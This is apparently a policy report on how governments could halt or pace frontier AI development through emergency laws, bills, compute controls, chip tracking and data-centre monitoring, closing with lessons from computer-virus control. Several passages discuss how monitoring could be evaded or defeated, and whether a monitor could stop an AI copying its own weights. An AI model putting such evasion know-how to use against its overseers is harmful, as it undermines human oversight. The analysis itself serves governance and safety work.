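Older American laws give a president other options. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared a national emergency block dealings in which foreigners have an interest. The threat must come largely from abroad, so the law fits a foreign state's theft of model weights better than an American company's own research.

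The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put defence contracts first, and allocate materials and facilities to national defence. In principle, a president could use it to assign a company's data centres to other work, which would leave fewer chips for automated research. But Congress wrote the Act to get things produced, and a court might object if a president used it to stop production. The Act's powers to demand information are easier to use. In 2023 President Biden used them to make developers report training runs above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked that requirement in January 2025.

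A president who acts without a statute has a weak legal position. In April 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled about eight weeks later, in June, that he had no power to do so. An AI halt that lasted eight weeks before a court ended it could still be valuable if research was moving fast, but a government should not count on having that long, since a judge can suspend an order within days.

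The European Commission has a clearer power. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the European market. If an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about large-scale harm, it can also require measures to reduce the risk. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before requiring anything, the Commission may open a "structured dialogue" in which the developer can offer its own commitments.

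A company would lose European customers in a recall, which is a real threat, but the recall would not stop an American developer from running research agents in California.

### The bills before Congress and California

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals that would give the US government statutory power to block dangerous models. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced models, and none would override stronger state laws.

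Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues think would formalise what the Trump administration already does. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, goes furthest. Under it, government evaluators inside the companies would test models before internal use and before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, could require a company to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this power would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

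Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary's power to order emergency halts would start almost immediately. Representative Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors, says in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that this power is for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". That limit is sensible for most purposes, but rapid self-improvement might not look like an immediate danger until late, just as it might not count as an incident under California's reporting law.

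Anthropic's draft bill has a worse version of the same problem. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, so very fast research alone would not be grounds for blocking a model.

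A limit on capability growth avoids the need to show that harm is imminent, but someone has to measure the growth. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which criticised an earlier federal proposal, warned that ways to measure recursive self-improvement and loss of control did not yet exist and would take years to develop. It also warned that Congress might override state laws before it had a replacement ready. The three current bills avoid that danger by leaving stronger state laws in place.

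California's SB 27, which Senator Josh Becker introduced on 8 December, relies on quantities that are easier to measure. It would apply to developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research, and would cap the share of their compute they may use for that research. Developers would also have to wait for a set period after last changing a model's weights before using the model to automate research. In the meantime, they could still train the model further, test it, sell access to it or use it for safety work. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think the bill could meaningfully slow AI development, but they are not neutral because they advised one of its co-sponsoring organisations.

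An order also works only if the company can carry it out. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the House introduced in July, would require developers to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models. The Department of Homeland Security could then order emergency action against a system that might cause catastrophic harm, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office (*House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026).

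| Law or bill | What it allows or would allow | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Barring foreigners from a model unless the developer has a licence | In force, used in June |
| EU AI Act | Restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model in the EU | Powers in force since 2 August |
| FRONTIER Act | Blocking dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards | Proposed |
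| MONITOR Act | Refusing approval for a release | Introduced on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Testing before internal use, blocking releases and limiting the growth of capabilities | Discussion draft |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ordering a developer to slow down, suspend or shut down a model | Introduced in July |
| California's SB 27 | Capping research compute and delaying the use of new models in research | Introduced on 8 December |

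### Why companies cannot simply agree to slow down

Companies might not need an order if they could agree among themselves to slow down. Over one weekend in September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and other AI companies called for slower development. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin argues that each company is in a prisoner's dilemma, unwilling to slow down without some assurance that the others will not take advantage. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and investors tend to punish a company that slows its own product.

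A binding agreement would give each company that assurance, but American antitrust law may forbid it. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to produce less is a classic example. If the leading developers all promised to delay their next models, customers would wait longer for better products. The government could prosecute the companies, and customers could sue for three times their losses.

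Good intentions are not a reliable antitrust defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a professional engineering society's rule against its members competing on price. The society argued that cheap work would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act does not let competitors decide that competition itself is bad for the public. Developers could reply that they were agreeing on a safety standard, and courts often allow reasonable standards. An agreement to test models in a certain way before using them would therefore be easier to defend than an agreement to stop training for six months.

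Companies can lawfully slow down in several ways. A company can act alone, as Anthropic did when it delayed its next training run. Competitors can obey a government order that applies to all of them. The Defense Production Act also lets the government approve voluntary agreements between competitors and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this provision in 2020 to coordinate medical equipment supplies during the pandemic. Whether it could cover an agreement to slow development is untested, and officials would have to connect the slowdown to national defence.

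Competitors may also petition the government together, even for a rule that would restrict competition. *Pacing the Frontier*, the July statement, was such a petition. Its 1,386 signatories asked the US government to back international work on the tools that would make a slowdown possible if the world needed one. They gave the same reason as Martin, writing that competition pressures every company and country not to slow down alone. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown or for any particular company to stop.

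Senior people shared the worry, and the signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. But support varied by company. Of the 1,134 signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* in late July, 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Some signatories added reservations. Ilya Sutskever, who now runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* that pacing would work only internationally and that "a bad implementation can make things worse." John Schulman of Thinking Machines, another AI company, wanted developers to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government got involved.

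Congress has responded with at least one bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which Rep. Whitesides's office presents as a direct answer to the statement. The bill would have CAISI track how well AI systems can research and develop their successors. This would help officials decide when to slow development, but monitoring alone would not let them do it.

### The case against strong halt powers

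A government that can stop one company can favour its rivals. Just Security said it was unclear why officials had singled out Anthropic, and that some people suspected the company was a target because of its quarrel with the Defense Department. On the day Lutnick partly lifted the ban, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners. Competitors might also use complaints to get each other's products withdrawn. Amazon, whose warning helped prompt the June order, invests in Anthropic but also makes models that compete with Claude.

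Officials could also use a halt power to win concessions unrelated to safety. In June, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove notes that the risk of the government switching off its models at any time could have hindered the sale. A company in that position might agree to major demands, including military uses it had previously refused. No public evidence shows that this happened, but it is hard to rule out because the order and the talks were secret.

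A halt also harms people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic wrote that it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people, and that security staff use abilities like the disputed ones every day to protect systems. European officials were frustrated to find that their access depended on decisions in Washington. Albergotti added that the government might be overreacting and hurting the United States in its competition with China. A mistaken halt of a few weeks does limited damage, but a halt with no end date could deprive people of medicines and other benefits for years.

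These are good reasons to dislike how the government acted in June. They are weaker objections to halt powers in general, because companies would still face government control without a new statute. The United States already had export controls and an informal approval system, and it used them with less explanation than any of the pending bills would probably allow.

Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its draft bill would have independent evaluators examine models and report any imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. High thresholds for harm protect companies from arbitrary orders, but Anthropic has an interest in keeping them high because the law would apply to it. The draft also lets developers pay the evaluators, as long as the payment does not depend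 on the results.

A court could check an urgent order soon after the government issued it, as already happens under American surveillance law. In an emergency, the attorney general can authorise surveillance without a warrant, but has to apply to a special court within seven days. The court's judges can read classified evidence. If a halt expired after a week unless such a court approved it, the government could still act within hours, and a company would not have to wait months for a hearing. The judges would need technical advisers who did not work for a developer.

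Treating all frontier developers alike would reduce favouritism further. It would also stop rivals from overtaking a company that reported a problem, so companies would have less reason to hide problems. But evidence about one company's model may not justify stopping the others.

### Rehearsing the decision

Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* argues that a legislature can authorise an emergency shutdown in a sentence, but that it is harder to know what evidence should trigger it, who may act and whether the procedure works. Officials could answer these questions in a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through an invented crisis and make the decisions they would make in a real one.

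The exercises held so far have mostly tested things other than ordering a halt. In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency brought together more than 50 specialists from government and industry to practise responding to an AI security incident. The lessons went into a January 2025 guide on how companies and agencies should share information. Sharing information would help them notice a problem, but the participants did not have to decide whether to halt a developer's research.

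Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the future of AI, comes closer to the decisions that matter here. Players act as governments and AI companies and choose what to research, regulate and share over several simulated years. After 43 games over four years, its organisers found that races between the teams tended to destabilise the game, that company and national interests were hard to reconcile, and that avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on cooperation. The findings are only suggestive of how real officials would behave, because they are the organisers' impressions and the game's rules shaped what players could do.

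A more useful exercise would give serving officials incomplete evidence about a model that no customer had used, and make them write the halt order. They would have to decide which law to use and what happens to the chips, the older models and the agents already running. The company's lawyers and engineers should take part too, because Anthropic, not the government, had to work out in one evening how to carry out the June order.

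## Restricting development through chips and data centres

When officials restrict one model, its developer can move the research to another within hours. OpenAI's chips similarly moved to other work in August. Most proposals for stricter control therefore target compute, because every training run and research agent needs chips that someone has made, sold and installed.

### Why chips are easier to control than code

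*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that compute is easier to control than the other things a developer needs, which are data, algorithms and skilled people. Later proposals rely on this argument. Large training runs use thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. A seller can supply one customer and refuse another, and a regulator can count both the chips and the operations they perform. Very few companies can make the chips. Algorithms are much harder to control, since a researcher can explain one to a competitor in conversation.

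Sastry and colleagues argued that governments should regulate how companies develop dangerous models, as well as how people use them. Once a model exists, a thief can run a copy on a small number of computers, and a criminal gang or a hostile state will not follow the rules for using it.

Chip production is still very concentrated. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory. Governments that wanted to stop the supply of new AI chips would have to deal with only a handful of firms.

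The chips already in use are harder to account for. Of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, but the owners of roughly a million might remain unknown. Investigators may also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house about 15% of the total, although it looked only for the largest sites.

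The concentration may not last if governments exploit it heavily. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that nobody can build frontier AI without frontier compute, but warns that each new control gives rival countries another reason to develop their own chip industry. This is a good argument against using controls carelessly, but a weaker one against using them in an emergency, because a new chip industry takes many years to build.

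### A regime built on a training limit

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes how governments could use compute to restrain AI development if they decided it was too dangerous. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that advocates an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

Governments would first ban any training run that used more than a set number of computing operations. To enforce the ban, they would make anyone with more than a certain number of AI chips move them into monitored data centres. Inspectors and monitoring equipment there would check that nobody was using the chips for banned training or tampering with the monitoring. Officials would track each new chip from the factory to a monitored site so that nobody could build up an unmonitored stock. Governments would also restrict research that could make the limit useless,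 such as work on cheaper training methods or on training one model across many scattered sites. Each state would let the others verify that it was complying.

Barnett would let people keep using existing models, on the assumption that none of them could cause a catastrophe or help much in building a model that could. This assumption is already open to doubt, since Claude was leading a quarter of Anthropic's research by August. If it is wrong, governments would have to control who runs models as well as who trains them.

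Koopmanschap and Barten examined eight proposals of this type and asked which parts would still work if dangerous models needed less compute. They expect control inside a monitored site to remain effective, because inspectors can watch each chip and, as a last resort, the operator can cut the power to all of them from a single point. Tracking new chips should also keep working while so few factories make them. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. Their analysis covers only what is technically possible, so legal or commercial objections might stop a government sooner.

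The limits on research are the least developed part of the plan. Barnett thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would need them, because better methods would otherwise make the training limit ineffective. He suggests that officials keep track of leading researchers and interview them regularly, which may be feasible because few people can advance the frontier. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that inspectors could review training data, and that software could scan requests to AI models for signs of banned research.

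McGinnis's old objection applies here, since nobody can say in advance which ideas will advance AI. A ban on publishing algorithms would also face a legal challenge in the United States, where a federal appeals court held in a 2000 encryption case that the First Amendment protects source code. Interviews would reveal much less once AI agents did most of the research, because a developer could continue a banned project with a few people directing thousands of agents.

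### Which failures governments could undo

Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, sorts them into four groups, and judges how hard each would be to reverse.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | | Losing track of existing chips or of new production | Someone defeating the monitoring |
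| Erosion of the training limit | Better algorithms; new methods, including running models for longer | Training across scattered sites; failure of the limits on research | |
| Dangerous models | Developing one; releasing one; releasing one that can operate without people | | |
| Politics | | Dependence on AI; a less favourable balance between states | Company lobbying; states refusing inspection; weak penalties |

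The five failures that Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse all involve information, either a method that people have learned or a model that they can copy. A government that loses track of chips can still search for them, and the chips eventually wear out, but nobody can make researchers forget a cheaper way to train a model.

Barnett includes merely developing a dangerous model among these five because the developer could delete the model but could not prove to other states that it had deleted every copy. A single government dealing with a company on its own territory might accept weaker evidence, so the judgement is probably too pessimistic for domestic control.

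Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how capable a model must be to start an intelligence explosion. Barnett therefore advises governments to act early, before they can tell whether they have passed a point of no return. This argument could justify almost any restriction at almost any time, but most of the measures Barnett recommends now are fairly cheap, such as finding out where the chips are, paying for research on monitoring and requiring developers to report what their models can do.

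### How a training limit wears away

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same level of ability with less compute. According to Barnett, estimates of how fast the requirement falls range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. If it falls k-fold each year, the number of years it takes to fall a hundredfold is

t = log 100 ÷ log k

Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 10^26 operations today.

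| Yearly fall in the compute required | Time until 10^25 is enough | Time until 10^24 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 1.1 years |

Training runs that need less computation can use smaller data centres. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a real training run might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, 10^26 operations would take 25,000 chips nearly four months, and 10^24 operations would take 1,000 chips a month. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites reliably find sites with more than about 10,000 H100s. A site with 1,000 needs only the sort of cooling equipment that hospitals and supermarkets use. The figure of 10,000 comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

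Automated research would speed up the erosion. In the 17-month projection, training efficiency doubles in the first 4.5 months after full automation, a rate of about sixfold a year. At that rate, the requirement would fall a hundredfold in two and a half years, but with the projected acceleration it would do so in 16 months. The first tenfold fall would take about 11 months and the second less than five, so a government that revised its limit once a year would soon be far behind. Even the doubling in pace that METR tentatively found at Anthropic would cut the 2.6 years in the table to 1.3 if it carried over to efficiency.

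A limit on training computation can also be out of date from the start. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that a threshold of 10^26 on its own could miss capable models, and said that relying on it had left the Hugging Face break-in outside the rules, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

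Anthropic accepted a threshold of 10^26 as a starting point when it supported California's law, but since June it has recommended 10^25. McCandlish expects the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites the opposite recommendation, made to European experts, to raise the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 because the largest training runs keep growing. The two recommendations have different aims, since a regulator has to raise the threshold over time to cover only the biggest projects, but lower it to cover every model above a fixed level of danger.

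Kaplan's disclosure also raises a problem for some of the stricter proposals. The four hard limits that Koopmanschap and Barten list range from 10^24 to 10^27 training operations. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes 10^27, along with a limit of 10^20 operations a second on how fast a model may run. Most of the 2026 Claude models used less than a tenth of that training limit, so it would not have stopped Anthropic from building them, although Aguirre would also require licences from 10^25 operations. A limit of 10^24 would stop any similar training run, but it would also rule out new models trained with as much computation as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 and which outside researchers think took about 2 × 10^25 operations.

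In *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure really bad news for agreements that depend on verifying compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" models need not include the strongest ones. He guessed that Claude Fable 5 had taken about 3 × 10^26 operations, but that methods developed since would cut the requirement to about 10^26, a threefold fall within a year. Anthropic has not published the figures for individual models that would settle the matter.

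Restrictions may erode more slowly at small sites because many new methods help large training runs much more than small ones (Davidson, 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). In an invented example, a method improves efficiency by 10% in a small run and fourfold in a run 100,000 times larger. If much of the recent progress is of this kind, someone with 1,000 chips would gain less from it than the frontier developers have. Davidson thinks the effect only slightly weakens the case for a software explosion, and he wants AI companies to publish data showing how large it is.

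### Why running a model is harder to restrict

Barnett estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but that a few chips can then run it. The weights of the largest openly published models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

If a developer trains a model on 100,000 chips and each copy needs eight chips to run, the same chips can run 12,500 copies when training ends, and each copy can work on many tasks at once. Someone who steals the weights can run a copy on a single eight-chip server. A government that wants to prevent anyone from running the finished model therefore has to watch every server of that size, whereas preventing the training requires watching only a small number of very large sites.

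The law has concentrated on training. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing rules that use compute thresholds and finds that running a model triggers no duty under any of them. Yet a model can become more capable without further training if its developer lets it work longer on each problem. Barnett notes that this may be less alarming if it takes a lot of compute, since developers could then do it only at large sites, which would probably be monitored.

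Because of the imbalance, a training limit might take effect too late to restrict self-improvement. A model good enough to do AI research could find better methods by running, without anyone starting a training run above the limit. Barnett considers this one of the main reasons for governments to act before such a model exists.

### Whether an explosion could do without large data centres

A rapid software explosion would need many copies of a model working as research agents, plus enough chips for their experiments. If an eight-chip server can support 400 agents at once, a million agents would need 20,000 chips just to run, and their experiments would need more. Satellites can reliably find a site with 10,000 chips.

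Experiments use a large share of the compute in AI development. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a hypothetical typical developer that uses about two thirds of its compute to make its models more capable, counting both experiments and the agents that help with them. The real proportions vary between companies, and Anthropic has begun to publish its own.

A hidden group with 1,000 chips would almost certainly progress much more slowly than a frontier developer with hundreds of thousands. It could use all its chips to run 50,000 agents, leaving none for experiments, or perhaps run 25,000 agents that share the other 500 chips for all their experiments. The hidden group matters mainly if a government stops the frontier developer for a long time, because the group would then eventually catch up, even with slow progress.

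A government could slow self-improvement by limiting chips if useful experiments need a lot of computing power, but whether they do is unsettled. If small experiments are enough, limits on chips would do less to slow self-improvement, even though it would be faster and governments would most need the limits.

Even in that scenario, the process would probably begin in a frontier developer's known data centres. But the home government would lack a suitable rule, because thousands of experiments could each stay well below a training-compute threshold. A limit on the total compute a developer uses for research, as in California's SB 27, would cover these experiments.

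Under Dean and Larsen's proposal for such a limit, a developer would log every job on its chips, recording who ran it, for how long and with what code and data. Staff and AI systems would sort the jobs by whether they make models more capable. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. In their example, the share of computing spent on making models more capable falls from 66% to 20%, while the share spent on serving customers rises to 51%. They acknowledge that a company determined to mislead the auditor could defeat the basic version. They think further measures could hold the error to about 6%, but no auditor has yet tried the full scheme at a frontier developer.

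A limit on research compute also becomes less effective over time. Cutting research's share from 66% to 20% would leave it with less than a third of its chips. If the compute needed to run each agent halved every 4.5 months, the company could run as many research agents as before after about eight months. In practice it would take longer, because the cut would slow the research that makes agents more efficient. The company would also still be short of chips for experiments. Even so, the government would have to keep lowering the limit to hold the pace down.

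### How ready the monitoring is

A government can rely on a company's logs only if it can check them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on 18 interviews with experts to describe six largely independent ways of checking how a large AI data centre uses its chips. Security features inside each chip could record what it runs. Devices outside the chips could monitor the data passing between them, or measure their power use and compare it with what the declared work should need. The other three methods rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and intelligence agencies.

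States would need little preparation to start using the methods that depend on people, but nobody knows how many violations these methods would catch. The technical methods may give more precise results but need much more research. Baker and colleagues found plausible solutions to every problem they identified, but many of the devices either do not exist yet or have never been seriously tested against attempts to defeat them.

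Ansari, a computer engineer at the University of Chester, rated 20 hardware measures by how close they are to use. Cloud companies already keep billing records that show who used which chips and for how long, and data centre operators already meter their buildings' power use. Where the operator cooperates, software has distinguished AI training from other work with 95% accuracy, which means about 50 wrong labels for every 1,000 jobs. A treaty between rivals would most need chips that reliably count their own operations, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and limits built into the hardware, but these are much further from use.

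Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop on-chip metering, which would then take another four years to become widespread. Even if the compute needed for a dangerous model fell only threefold a year, it would fall about 400-fold over five and a half years, the shortest time in that estimate. A system designed to monitor training runs of 10^26 operations could arrive when runs of less than 10^24 were enough to produce a dangerous model.

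Researchers are still working on the basic measurements. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) examined whether the electric current flowing into a chip could confirm what the owner said the chip was doing. It used measurements from an Nvidia H200, which is far from checking a building with 100,000 chips. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists hardware checks among its research topics and notes that engineers must still make them efficient and fit them into real data centres.

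A government could control a domestic company with just inspectors and records of computing jobs. If these did not establish what some of the chips were doing, the government could have those chips switched off, and an inspector could easily confirm that a rack had no power. More advanced monitoring would let a government stop dangerous research without shutting down other services in the same building, which would make a halt cheaper and easier to order.

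### What it would cost ordinary users

Most people would notice little if monitoring covered only large training runs. They do not own thousands of AI chips, and under Barnett's plan they could keep using the models they already had. They would miss out on improvements from new models while the limit lasted. If monitoring failed and governments had to switch chips off, people would also lose existing services.

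Smaller organisations would face a more immediate disadvantage. Barnett wants governments to limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and have these buyers rent computing time from cloud companies instead, because chips in a few large data centres are easier to track. A university or start-up could still do most of its work, but it would depend on a cloud company's prices and rules. Barnett also suggests requiring new chips to confirm their location securely to function. A fault in that system could shut down chips whose owners had done nothing wrong.

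Monitoring training need not be very intrusive, since an inspector may need to know only how many operations a job used and what type of job it was. Monitoring the use of models is far more intrusive. To check every request for signs of banned research, software would have to read people's questions about their health, legal problems and unpublished work. Dean and Larsen's scheme would keep transcripts of many customers' conversations in the company's log, except where contracts forbid storing them.

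Monitoring also gives power to whoever runs it. A government that can see how every large data centre uses its chips could spy on competitors or political opponents, and a remote off switch could be abused in the same way as other powers to halt development. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of a remote switch. They also recommend technology that can confirm a company has complied without revealing its models, data or code. Sastry and colleagues say governments should regularly reconsider which chips they control, and use controls on compute only for risks serious enough to justify acting before harm occurs.

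The simplest protection that Sastry and colleagues propose is to exempt small-scale computing from controls. This works only while dangerous models need a lot of compute. According to a 2023 estimate, between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide drew more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, and between 10,000 and 30,000 drew more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100. One of the agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would begin monitoring at just 16 H100s, which a university department might own.

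## What the control of computer viruses shows

Monitoring everyone who owns 16 AI chips could mean supervising thousands of organisations. Governments have some experience of policing computers on that scale from about four decades of trying to suppress malicious software.

People who doubt that outsiders could control a self-improving AI often cite the experience with computer viruses. The United States passed its main law against computer crime in 1986, Britain followed in 1990, and most countries now have similar laws. Criminals still spread malicious software every day, and some of the programs that police shut down have come back. The doubters argue that if governments can't get rid of fairly simple programs written by students and petty criminals, they will not control one that spreads by itself and is cleverer than the people hunting it. A model's weights are also a file, so switching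 off one server would not remove copies held elsewhere.

A virus, in the strict sense, copies itself into other programs and spreads when people run or share them. A worm spreads from computer to computer without anyone's help. A botnet is a group of infected computers that someone controls remotely.

### Kurzweil's more hopeful reading

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil (2006) found the same history reassuring. When viruses first appeared, some people predicted they would eventually become sophisticated enough to make computer networks useless. They did become more sophisticated, but the networks kept working. He compared the people who write fixes and antivirus programs to an immune system that responds to each new threat "within hours, or days". Viruses caused billions of dollars of damage, but he thought the benefits of electronic communication were hundreds of times larger.

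Kurzweil credited the control of computer viruses partly to the lack of regulation. Nobody has to certify a programmer or approve a security product, so defenders can release a fix as soon as it is ready, and they have the same tools as the attackers. He had made a similar case at greater length in 2005, adding that most virus writers would hold back if they expected their programs to kill people, and that society would respond far more seriously to programs that did.

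But he did not extend this optimism to AI that was more intelligent than people. He expected a greater intelligence to get around any technical barrier built by a lesser one, and hoped instead that AI would absorb the values of an open society. Anyone who cites viruses as evidence that defences would keep up with a self-improving AI is therefore claiming more than he did.

### Why no program can detect every virus

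Some of the pessimism about viruses rests on a mathematical proof. In *Cure of Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1984) asked whether a program could always tell if any other program was a virus.

Suppose someone has written a perfect virus detector, D. Cohen describes a program that contains D and first runs it on itself. If D classifies the program as a virus, the program infects nothing, so it isn't a virus. If D classifies it as harmless, the program infects another program, so it is a virus. D is wrong either way, so a perfect detector cannot exist.

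This version has a small gap because it assumes that D does not itself spread. Cohen later closed the gap with a proof based on the halting problem. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing had shown that no general method can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. A perfect virus detector would provide such a method, so it cannot exist.

Detecting viruses by watching what a program does runs into the same difficulty as reading its code. Cohen defined a virus as a program that modifies other programs to include a possibly altered copy of itself. An ordinary compiler that produces a new version of itself fits this definition. Whether it does harm depends on its input, so the detector has to judge that input too, which raises the same problem. A virus can also vary its copies by inserting random, meaningless instructions between the ones it needs, and no program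 can always tell whether two such versions do the same thing.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this kind of reasoning to AI. They imagined a safety program that predicts whether an AI would harm people and blocks it if so. The safety program needs a procedure, Harm(R, D), that can always determine correctly, in a finite time, whether running any program R on any input D would harm people.

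For any program T and input I, one can build a larger program that first runs T on I in isolation and then, if T halts, does something harmful. The larger program harms people if and only if T halts on I, so applying Harm to it would reveal whether T halts. Since this would work for every T and I, it would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no procedure can solve. So no procedure can do what Harm is supposed to do.

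This much applies to programs in general. To reach a conclusion about AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program, on inputs as complicated as the state of the world. The Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines* told the public that controlling such an AI would be "fundamentally impossible". Alfonseca and colleagues are more careful in the paper itself, where they accept that approximate methods exist. At best, they write, people would have to live with an error rate that could be as small as they liked, but never zero.

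### Living with the proofs

CSER, a University of Cambridge centre that studies catastrophic risks, objects in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that engineers need to check only the program they have built, not every possible program. They can also design that program to be easier to check. Similarly, mathematicians can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. CSER adds that developers could design an AI not to run arbitrary programs.

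That last suggestion fits today's research agents badly, because they are useful for writing and running new code. But the theorem also depends on programs that may run forever. Someone could, in principle, find out whether a program does something harmful in its first hour by running it for an hour in a sealed copy of its surroundings. Predicting what a large AI system will do is hard because nobody can make a sealed copy of the world, not because of Turing's proof.

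Detection also doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. Evans (2017) writes in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless". Cohen made the same point in his original work. For any virus there is a detector that can catch it, but for any detector there is a virus that can evade it, so he suggested accepting some false alarms and missed viruses to catch most viruses. Antivirus companies have built businesses on this approach. How many misses are acceptable depends on how many threats the detector has to catch and how much harm each miss does. A monitor that misses one dangerous action in 1,000 would let through ten out of 10,000. That miss rate is tolerable for a junk mail filter but might not be for a monitor meant to stop an AI from copying its own weights.

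A second approach is to restrict what can run, so that nobody has to recognise every dangerous program. Cohen (1984) concluded that a system can be protected only if it limits how far information spreads, allows no sharing at all, or cannot run general-purpose programs. He thought only the first was practical. His journal version, *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987), still describes defence as infeasible in large classes of systems. Yet hundreds of millions of people now own iPhones, which limit sharing in roughly this way. They normally run only software that Apple has approved, and although spyware makers have broken into them, epidemics of self-spreading malware are almost unknown.

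An AI data centre could follow the same principle by running only registered and approved jobs, on machines that could not connect to the outside. Unknown programs would not start, so the operator would not have to decide whether they were dangerous. Neither theorem rules out this approach, but legitimate users would have to wait for approval, and the restriction would depend on the approval system having no exploitable flaws.

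### What laws and police achieved

In November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released the first worm to spread widely across the internet. It infected several thousand computers, according to *Internet Quarantine* by Moore, Shannon and colleagues. Morris had apparently not meant to do damage. He designed the worm to check whether a computer was already infected, but he also programmed it to ignore the answer one time in seven, in case someone faked the answer. As a result, copies piled up on the computers until they stopped working.

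Within weeks of the worm's release, the Pentagon's research agency funded a permanent emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University, and other countries later set up their own. In 1990 a jury convicted Morris under the 1986 computer crime law, and a judge gave him three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of about $10,000. The conviction established that releasing a worm was a crime, but it did not deter everyone.

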